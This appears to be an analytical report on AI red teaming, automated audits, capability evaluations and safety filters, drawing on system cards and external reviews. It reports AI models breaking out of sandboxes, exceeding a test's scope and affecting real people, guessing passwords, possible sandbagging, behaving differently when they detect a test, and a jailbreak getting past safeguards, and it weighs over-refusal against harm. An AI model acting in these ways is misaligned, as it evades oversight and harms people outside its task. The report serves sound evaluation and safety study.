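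Users chose for themselves whether to automate, so the 22-point gap can't be credited to automation alone. People who can write a script probably know more about attacking chatbots. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge another bias: someone who solves a challenge within minutes has little reason to write a script. The way the researchers sorted sessions may also have favoured automation. They began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and two language models on less obvious cases. A visitor who typed three attempts and left therefore counts as a manual failure. Some of the gap may reflect persistence, although persistence is also much of what a company gains from automation.

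Even a well-designed comparison of human testers and automated tools would have to define what makes it fair. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that human attackers in open competitions range from experts to beginners, so their average understates what skilled people can do. Automated methods may also make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, at a very different cost per attempt. A success rate per attempt would penalise these methods even if they found more failures in less time. A company choosing between the two would learn more by comparing how many distinct, serious failures each finds for the same money.

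Later work tests models that attack without a person directing each step. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes AIRTBench, a set of 70 challenges, of which the best models solved up to 61%. These models were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on difficult challenges. The results date from 2025, and current models would probably solve more.

Models can also devise methods of attack, a task Mulla and colleagues had suggested leaving to people. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a tool whose attacks on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 75% of the time with only human-devised methods, 78% with only model-proposed methods, and 82% with both. The differences are small, but they count against the idea that only people can invent new methods. However, the tests used risk categories from an existing benchmark, so the tool was finding new routes to harms that people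 had already named.

Crucible and AIRTBench also suit automation because software can check whether a secret has been revealed. It can't check in the same way whether a reply to a grieving customer was cold, so a pharmacy's problems may be less suited to automation.

### Anthropic's automated behavioural audit

Anthropic uses automated tools to search for a wider range of unwanted behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, reports tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. For the automated behavioural audit, the company ran about 4,100 sessions on Mythos 5.1. In each session, an investigator model received one of about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions and probed Mythos 5.1.

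The investigator could write the system prompt, play the user, supply tools and simulate their results. It could also go back to an earlier point and try something else, so one session might contain dozens of conversations. A judge model then scored the behaviour on several dozen dimensions, such as fraud, flattery and bypassing human approval. Mythos 5, an earlier model, was both the judge and one of the two investigators. The other was a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards.

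The judge scored every transcript on nearly every dimension, relevant or not, so Anthropic uses the scores mainly to compare models. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse overall than Opus 5, another Anthropic model, and better than Mythos 5. It was more willing than Opus 5 to believe users who claimed, without proof, to have permission for something harmful. Anthropic's staff read hundreds of transcripts, and the tools generated tens of thousands for the whole assessment.

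The company lists seven potential blind spots in the audit:

- Simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would.
- Flaws in the simulated computers can reveal to the model that it is in a test, which may change its behaviour.
- The audit has limited coverage of very long tasks, during which a model may gradually come to accept something it would have refused at the start.
- The investigator plays any other AI agents in a scenario, and real groups of agents may behave differently.
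- Most sessions are in English, so the scores give too little weight to misbehaviour that is more common in other languages.
- The audit uses jailbreaks mostly to study misuse and doesn't look for subtler changes in a model's behaviour afterwards.
- It has only some coverage of tasks that a model can't complete without breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which it works.

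Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. According to the resulting review, the list did not mention that some rare but serious behaviours were thinly covered. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterise behaviour that rare. A behaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000 has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing at all in a set of 4,100.

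Some of the failures that tests miss are not rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Behaviour that occurs in about a fifth of runs is easy to find once a test includes the conditions that lead to it. Anthropic acknowledges in the September card that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

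Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic examined the last gap on its list more closely. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The September audit had scored Mythos 5.1 about level with Opus 5 on escape attempts, but readers could not have inferred from that score that it would make them in a fifth of such scenarios.

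The fall to 3.1% is hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic used the models' internal activity during the audit to score how much awareness of being tested shaped their behaviour. This awareness appeared to influence a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour.

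Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the 3.1% figure too low. But it may also act more recklessly if it concludes that nothing around it is real, a risk that Anthropic added to its audit in September. An automated investigator can't settle the question by running more of the same scenarios.

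### Who thinks of the failure first

Some of Anthropic's most useful searches began when a person noticed something odd. While reviewing Mythos 5.1's training by hand, staff saw that some exercises presented a login screen without giving the model login details, and rewarded it for guessing passwords. The staff then built an automated test from other exercises without this fault, and every Claude model they tried looked for or guessed login details in every run.

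People can also discover that a search has left something out. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, which even a careful check of the original 141,000 transcripts would not have found.

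Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No human team could have searched that many transcripts, and the search was possible because Anthropic now knew what to look for.

Automated tools are the better choice when someone can state the goal and check the result, as with a leaked secret, an excessive dose or a sign of internet access in a log. They try far more variations than people do and can increasingly invent their own methods. Human testers are still more likely to come up with the first idea of what to look for when nobody has named the harm, or when a test lacks the conditions that would produce it.

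That division partly reflects what people ask tools to do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares instructions for human testers with instructions for AI agents. Instructions for humans tend to be specific to a field and draw on the testers' expertise, while instructions for agents tend to target harm in general. An agent told only to find harmful behaviour in a pharmacy chatbot may never consider shared accounts, but it might if it also had a pharmacist's description of how families collect prescriptions.

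The comparisons of people and tools also measure success at goals that someone else has set, so they do not show which is better at thinking of new harms. The pharmacy could run a small test of this by having its pharmacists and a model independently list ways the chatbot could hurt someone. The team would then try to reproduce every failure that appears on only one list.

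## Expert judgement when capability tests stop giving answers

Red teamers look for ways a system misbehaves. Companies that build the most capable models also have to assess what a model could do in the wrong hands or on its own, such as help someone make a biological weapon or do AI research without people. Nobody can safely test for these dangerous capabilities directly, so developers test for skills that the capabilities would require.

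### How a test rules out a capability

If a model fails at something every AI researcher must be able to do, developers can conclude that it can't replace a researcher, which they call ruling out a capability. If the model passes, it may still be unable to replace one. Similarly, a reading test is enough to reject an applicant for a pharmacist's job who can't read a prescription, but an applicant who passes may still be unable to do the job.

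As models improve, a capability test can become saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates safe models from unsafe ones. The company then needs a harder test or has to ask people to judge, though saturation doesn't show that a model is dangerous. A harder test may use tasks that would take a person several weeks, and these are slow to design, run and mark.

Even a failed test rules out a capability only if the testers got the model's best work. Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up machine-learning code, and estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times as fast. The model's best result was 190 times with the company's standard supporting software and 427 times with experimental software. Testers who had only the standard software would have put the model well below the 40-hour mark.

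### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Newer models have overtaken it, but its system card describes in unusual detail what a company does when its capability tests stop giving answers. Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have to make a written case that the company had reduced the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

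Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out:

| Task | Mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up machine-learning code | 100 times | 427 times at best |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 21.99 at best |
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 at best |
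| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% |

The two failures didn't settle the matter, because someone could be a good junior researcher without ever writing a compiler. Anthropic decided that these tests no longer helped rule out the capability, and based its finding mainly on a survey of its own technical staff.

In the survey, 16 people answered whether better supporting software and tools could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Several of the five who didn't say it was unlikely had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or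 became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final result as none out of 16.

Staff also said that the model missed simple solutions, struggled to revise a plan when new information arrived and lost track of large codebases. Separately, Anthropic found many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but that a new employee would have found straightforward. This is better evidence than the count of answers because it consists of actual failures. Still, Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and described the result as a grey zone.

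Following up with only five people can correct errors in only one direction. Suppose two of the eleven who answered "unlikely" had pictured a harder job than the survey meant, and would otherwise have answered "likely". Nobody asked them, so their mistake would have stayed in the result. The pharmacy would have the same problem if its clinicians reread only the conversations the judge had flagged.

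### METR's review

The evaluator METR examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and reported that one of the five people in the follow-up never directly answered the question. The accurate result was therefore that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

Its most damaging criticism is that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was too broad. Sixteen people who each estimated a 1% chance would have produced the same result as 16 who each estimated 45%, yet a company should act very differently in the two cases.

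The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level in question, and its introduction told staff that their answers would be a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording a minor issue, along with the risk that employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation. From the summaries it received, METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

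Sixteen is a small sample. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random from the staff and had all given the same answer, as many as 17% of staff could still have disagreed. Five of the 16 first answered that replacement was likely or already possible. In a random sample, that result would be consistent with anywhere from about 11% to 59% of staff holding that view. A larger survey would narrow those ranges, but with the same answer options, it still couldn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance.

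The sample wasn't random either. Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users of the model, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But people who have used a model less know less about what it can do. The choice also affected the survey's productivity estimates. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, which was lower than in earlier surveys that concentrated on heavy users.

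METR also doubted that the respondents were well calibrated. A person is well calibrated if the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of the respondents' guesses about what a model they had not used for long could do with better tools.

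Even a perfect survey on this question would not have addressed the risks of partial automation. METR argued that a model could speed up AI progress enormously, and bring the same risks as full automation, if it did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction. Anthropic also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

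Despite this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own test results and on months of people using the model without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The evidence that persuaded METR accumulated after release, so Anthropic could not have used it to decide whether to release the model in February.

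Similarly, the outside blogger thezvi thought in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and might lead to the wrong decision on a later one.

Anthropic made less depend on the survey by writing much of the safety case that the higher threshold would have required. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* explains that the company did this to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. The approach is sensible when being wrong would have serious consequences, but it moves the judgement into the safety case. One step in the argument is that the model's training tasks were too narrow to reward seeking power. Anthropic had no precise definition of "narrow", so it asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score each task from 0 to 100 for signs that it rewarded seeking power. None scored above 18. Without a definition,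 an 18 is hard to interpret, and the company still depended mostly on its researchers' intuition.

### Tests and experts on Mythos 5.1

By September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it had stopped running the automated research tests that Opus 4.6 had mostly passed. It based its finding on the views of staff, who had used the model heavily in their own work and didn't think it was close to replacing them, and on the absence of any sustained doubling of its research pace that it could credit to AI.

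Anthropic had also built a new test, CoBench, from its own history. The model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, and slightly below Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the test might be at fault, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations. This may be right, but the test is of little use if the company trusts its staff whenever the two disagree.

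Staff estimates can err in the other direction too. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them about four times as productive on average, while the company estimated that its overall research progress had less than doubled. METR suspected that the employees' figure was too high. People who overrate a model's help may also overrate its chances of replacing a colleague, in which case their answer of "unlikely" would be more reassuring. The leading wording of the Opus 4.6 survey would have biased answers in the opposite direction, and nobody has measured either effect.

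Automated tests and experts gave different impressions on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the few leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two automated virology tasks, both above the 0.80 mark. It scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test, where human experts averaged 0.22. As a precaution, Anthropic had already treated earlier models as having reached the lower threshold. These scores support doing the same for Mythos 5.1, but they could not show whether it had reached the higher threshold.

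Anthropic relied heavily on experts who worked through scenarios with the model and rated its uplift, meaning how much it adds to what a person could do without it. The scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. No expert gave the model a 4. Two of the three chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields.

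Two 3s and a 0 have a median of 3 and an average of 2, so choosing between them changes the result by a whole level. We can't tell from three ratings whether the chemists used the model differently, tried different problems or applied the scale differently. In a decision about misuse, the 0 shouldn't offset the 3s, because the danger comes from the people who get the most help. But a high rating can also come from a generous rater, so the useful next step would be to have each chemist rate the others' transcripts.

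The experts' written comments carried more weight than their numerical ratings. They reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, was too optimistic about its plans and sometimes misrepresented published findings. People who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. It may therefore help a novice less than an expert's rating suggests. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the higher threshold. Part of that uncertainty arose because the experts used an earlier version with its safety training removed, and its weaknesses may have been more pronounced.

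### Trials with a comparison group

Experts can rate how much a model helped, but an uplift trial measures the help by giving the same problem to one group with the model and another without it. In one trial of Opus 4.6, 20 biologists with doctorates wrote research plans. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the expert graders didn't consider any plan both highly creative and likely to succeed.

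Trials can mislead as well. In another trial, specialists had to write a demanding virology protocol, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. People using the older Opus 4 had two days and made 8.4 errors on average, those using Opus 4.5 had four days and made 5.6, and those using Opus 4.6 had three days and made 6.6. Groups with more time made fewer errors, so the higher error count with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5 may not mean that the newer model was less helpful. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference in time may explain some of the results.

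Anthropic also changed the warning threshold for this trial. It had treated an average below 4.5 critical errors as an important warning sign, but after consulting experts it lowered the figure to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. The average of 6.6 is above both thresholds, so the change didn't affect the finding on Opus 4.6. A model whose users averaged three errors would trigger the warning only under the old threshold.

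### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Some tests stop being informative because they never closely matched the danger. Anthropic plans to drop one automated biology test on which no model has reached even the lower level of concern. The company doubts that the scores show whether a design would work in reality, because the test can reject workable answers and accept unworkable ones. The software produced a score either way, so biologists had to notice the problem.

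Small technical changes can also affect test scores. When Anthropic updated the software for its multiple-choice virology test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider differences of this size meaningful.

The test of political influence campaigns had two faults. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training ran campaigns lasting several simulated weeks on invented social media platforms. It tried to discourage people from voting in one scenario and to inflame divisions within a country in the other. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, up from 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. Both of the newer model's scores were within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier.

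Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive. The test appeared to be saturated. It also used targets simulated by Claude, while the tier's definition depends on whether real people come to trust the model and keep the beliefs it gives them. Experts reading the transcripts would have to guess how other people would react. A study with human participants could measure this directly, but it would need careful limits on what the model could persuade them of.

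### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI faced a similar problem with cybersecurity before it released GPT-6 Astra in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reports that the company concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities, as defined in its safety policy. By the time of release, OpenAI (2026) described Astra as its first model to reach that level.

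Anthropic and OpenAI both combined tests with expert opinion, but treated doubt differently. OpenAI first announced that it couldn't rule out the critical level, then classed the model as having reached it. Anthropic also found it difficult to clearly rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold, but judged that the model was below it while preparing for the possibility that it wasn't. The two cases concern different dangers, and Anthropic has taken the more cautious approach elsewhere, as with its lower threshold for biological weapons. Because saturated tests usually leave doubt, a policy should specify in advance whether to treat a model as above or below a threshold when the evidence is unclear.

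Each company defined its own labels, so they can't be used to judge whether Mythos 5.1 is safer than Astra. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1, its strongest model for cyberattacks at the time, in the lower of its two cyber tiers, partly because it had not seen the model develop new kinds of attack.

Comparing two models from the same company can still be informative after a threshold test has saturated. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human red teaming, while avoiding needless refusals. But that result is little help in judging whether Astra's remaining failures are acceptable.

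Patience (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that Astra's system card also documents a real decline in how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This is a warning about future testing, because testers read that reasoning for, among other things, signs that a model has realised it is in a test.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Awareness of being tested made Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 harder to interpret, and it had already complicated tests of Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models and 50% for guessing. Testers who only counted the model's remarks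 would have concluded that it was less aware of tests than the earlier models, even though it was better at identifying them.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, saw no egregious misbehaviour in early versions of Opus 4.6. But the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of being tested so often that Apollo thought its tests could provide little evidence either way without substantial further work, and it declined to give a formal assessment. This expert judgement was useful because a table of good scores would have looked reassuring.

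Anthropic tried to measure directly how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Its researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and subtracted one recording from the other. This gave them a pattern associated with being tested, and they suppressed it while running the usual behavioural tests. Suppressing one such pattern made Opus 4.6 mention tests less and misbehave moderately more, mainly by complying with harmful instructions. Suppressing unrelated patterns had much smaller effects.

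So the ordinary test results may have made the model look somewhat better than it was. Anthropic points out another possible explanation, which is that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same with a request from a real criminal.

Good behaviour can completely hide the fact that a model is treating a conversation as a test. In one of the September tests, Mythos 5.1 talked to a user who had become dependent on it over many simulated months. It declined to make the user's major life decisions and kept encouraging them to turn to friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words repeatedly described the exchange as a scored exercise. These translations may be imperfect, and they came from an early version of the model. If they are right,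 the test shows that the model can treat a dependent user well, but is weaker evidence that it would do so when it took the user to be real.

Capability tests are less vulnerable, because a model that knows it is being tested still gets an informative score if it tries its best. The danger is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Anthropic had a model check 1,000 of Opus 4.6's transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging, and a researcher reviewed those it flagged. They found no explicit cases. The company also looked for abilities that had declined during training. Performance dropped markedly on eight of about 200 tasks. Anthropic had no clear explanation for two of these drops, but suspected harmless variation. It acknowledges that both checks could miss subtle sandbagging.

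A model can also affect its own test results if it is used to work on the testing software or analyse the results. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. The company didn't think this had created a significant risk, but warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Daily use shows how the model behaves when there are fewer signs that it is being tested, such as when an engineer gives it a real bug to fix. This is a good reason to take staff experience seriously, provided that the company collects it well.

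### Measuring what experts think

An expert's judgement is a measurement, and it needs the same checks as an automated judge's score. Anthropic's survey lacked some checks that would have taken little effort. METR recommends letting respondents give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)". It also recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and a record of what access each respondent had to the model and for how long.

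The company could measure how the question's wording affects answers by giving half the staff one version and half another. If it wants to clear up misunderstandings, it should contact all respondents or a random sample of them, regardless of how they answered.

Calibration takes longer to check. Staff could forecast events that soon have a clear outcome, such as whether the model will finish a particular project by Friday without help. If the things they call 10% likely happen 30% of the time, the company should not be reassured when they give a 10% chance that the model could replace a whole researcher. Staff who forecast small projects well may still misjudge that larger question, but poor forecasts on small projects would be a clear warning not to rely on their estimates.

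A larger survey also adds less information if everyone surveyed works in the same place. Colleagues read the same internal messages and hear the same stories about what the model got wrong, so they can make the same mistakes, as similar judge models do. Adding a few outsiders who have used the model on long projects may help more than adding another 20 employees.

The company should also record the spread of answers. Suppose 12 of 16 people put the chance at 2% and four put it at 40%. With Anthropic's question, all 16 would be counted as thinking it unlikely. The average is 11.5%, an estimate none of them gave. Before settling on a single number, the company should find out whether the four work on tasks that the other 12 have never given the model.

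## Choosing mitigations

Suppose testers find that the pharmacy's chatbot sometimes approves a full dose of paracetamol for customers who have already taken a cold remedy containing it. The company could respond in six ways, each of which would have some drawback for customers who were never in danger.

Retraining the model on corrected conversations could teach it to count both sources, however the customer words the question. But retraining is slow and can unintentionally change other behaviour, as OpenAI found with the flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

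Adding an instruction to the system prompt takes minutes and is easy to undo. The instruction could tell the chatbot to ask every customer which other medicines they have taken. But most customers would have to answer a question that doesn't affect their dose, and the model might sometimes fail to follow the instruction.

A filter is separate software, often a smaller AI model called a classifier, that checks either the customer's message before it reaches the chatbot (an input filter) or the reply before it reaches the customer (an output filter). An output filter would suit this fault better, because the question is harmless and only the answer can be dangerous. The filter can mistakenly withhold a correct answer.

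The company could also restrict access, for example by letting only its own staff ask about doses, but everyone else would lose the feature. Such restrictions often come with monitoring, so users lose some privacy. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Redesigning the product can take the risky step away from the model. Customers would tick their medicines on a list, and ordinary software would add up the paracetamol. This is probably the best fix here, since addition doesn't need a language model, but it gives everyone an extra step and fails if a medicine isn't on the list.

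Finally, the company could leave out dosage advice. Some customers would then guess, or ask a chatbot that nobody has tested for giving such advice. Frontier developers sometimes hold back whole models. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the pause to safeguards too weak to prevent misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays".

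Most products combine several mitigations. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 5% of harmful requests and its filter normally misses 5% of dangerous answers, only 0.25% of harmful requests should result in a dangerous answer reaching the user. The true figure will be higher if the wording that gets a dangerous answer from the model also makes the filter more likely to miss it.

### The same test before and after

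Automated tools are very good at checking what a mitigation changed, because they can run the same conversations on the old and new versions. When the pharmacy rewrote its prompt, failures fell from 50 in 1,000 conversations to 20. The new prompt may have fixed 30 failures and caused none, or fixed 35 and caused five. The failure rate is 2% either way, but software can immediately list any new failures, and a pharmacist can read five of them in ten minutes. The team should also run the old version twice to see how many results change by chance.

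Anthropic made such a comparison for its September system card. It gave its models harmful requests in seven languages, first with no system prompt and then with the one it uses on claude.ai. It did the same with harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, no prompt | With prompt | Harmless requests refused, no prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
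| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 did worst on harmful requests without the prompt, but almost as well as the best model with it. A business that builds its own product on the model without the prompt can't assume it will get the higher score.

The prompt cut Fable 5.1's failures on harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47% and made it refuse 0.34% of harmless ones. Harmless requests are much more common, so even this low rate could produce many needless refusals. In a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful, the prompt would prevent about 49 harmful replies and cause up to 3,400 needless refusals, or up to about 70 for each harmful reply prevented. The real number of refusals would be lower, because most requests don't touch on sensitive subjects.

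Some of the prevented replies may also have been useful. Without the prompt, most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted many such replies as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. A nurse at a needle exchange gives similar advice every day and might consider some of these replies good. If so, part of the measured improvement came from preventing useful replies.

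### Filters that stop more of everything

A filter usually gives each request a score and blocks those above a cut-off. If people have labelled a set of requests as harmful or harmless, software can calculate within seconds how many of each kind every possible cut-off would block. People still have to choose what share of the harmful requests the filter should stop, say, 99%, and the software can then find the cut-off that achieves this while blocking the fewest harmless ones.

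Suppose a product receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the company is choosing between two filters:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 950 (95%) | 990 (99%) |
| Harmful requests let through | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 (2%) | 59,940 (6%) |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 4.5% | 1.6% |

Filter B stops 40 more harmful requests but blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 harmless requests for each harmful one. It is the better choice only if letting a harmful request through is, on average, more than 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, which no measurement can determine. Letting through a request for an insulting poem about a colleague is almost certainly not that bad, but letting through a request for help growing a dangerous virus could be far more than 999 times as bad.

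The price also depends on how rare harmful requests are:

extra harmless requests blocked per extra harmful one stopped = (rise in share of harmless requests blocked ÷ rise in share of harmful requests stopped) × (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests)

Both shares rise by four percentage points here, so the first fraction is 1 and the ratio is 999,000 ÷ 1,000, or 999. If one request in 100 were harmful, the ratio would fall to 99, and if only one in 100,000 were, it would rise to 99,999. A company may not know which of these figures is closest, because it has to estimate the share of harmful requests with an imperfect judge.

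These figures are per request, but a determined person will try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would give someone a 64% chance of getting past filter A and an 18% chance of getting past filter B. Suspending accounts after repeated blocks would make either filter harder to beat, but it would also lock out some harmless users, particularly those whose work often triggers the filter.

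Filters tend to wrongly block some groups of users more than others. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests come from nurses, and filter B wrongly blocks 40% of those requests because they mention drugs and doses. Those 4,000 requests are less than 7% of the filter's wrong blocks. A manager who saw only the overall rate of 6% would not know that nurses could hardly rely on the product.

### Anthropic's filters for Fable

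Anthropic has had to make this trade-off repeatedly for Fable, the public version of its most capable model. Mythos, the version with looser safeguards, is available only to vetted users. When Fable's filters flag a request about cyberattacks or biology, an older or less capable Claude model usually answers it. A false alarm then does less harm, because the user gets a weaker answer rather than none.

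The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. The flagged traffic then goes to a separate language model, which examines it along with the probe's output and decides whether to block it.

Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than at any previous launch. The company expected this to frustrate users but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they blocked almost all biology questions, so a biology student could have run into them every day.

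A high block rate against one reported weakness can be a poor measure of a fix. In June, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. The company then trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

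Anthropic said that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in making the weakness look minor, but if its claim is right, the new filter kept very little from attackers while interrupting programmers. The 99% figure measures blocked requests and doesn't show how much harm the filter prevented.

For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was better at attacks. Its filters raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mainly helps people defending their own software. It still blocked the model from looking for them in compiled programs, which attackers usually have to work with when they don't have the source code.

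*Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity filters in Anthropic's coding tool intervened about 60% less often per session, partly because of that new permission. The drop therefore reflects both fewer mistakes by the filters and a less restrictive rule. Engineers can test whether a filter makes fewer mistakes, but changing the rule means deciding which risks to accept. When an automated attacker was allowed up to 400 calls to the model, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to misuse as Fable 5, which suggests that the company did not simply trade security for convenience.

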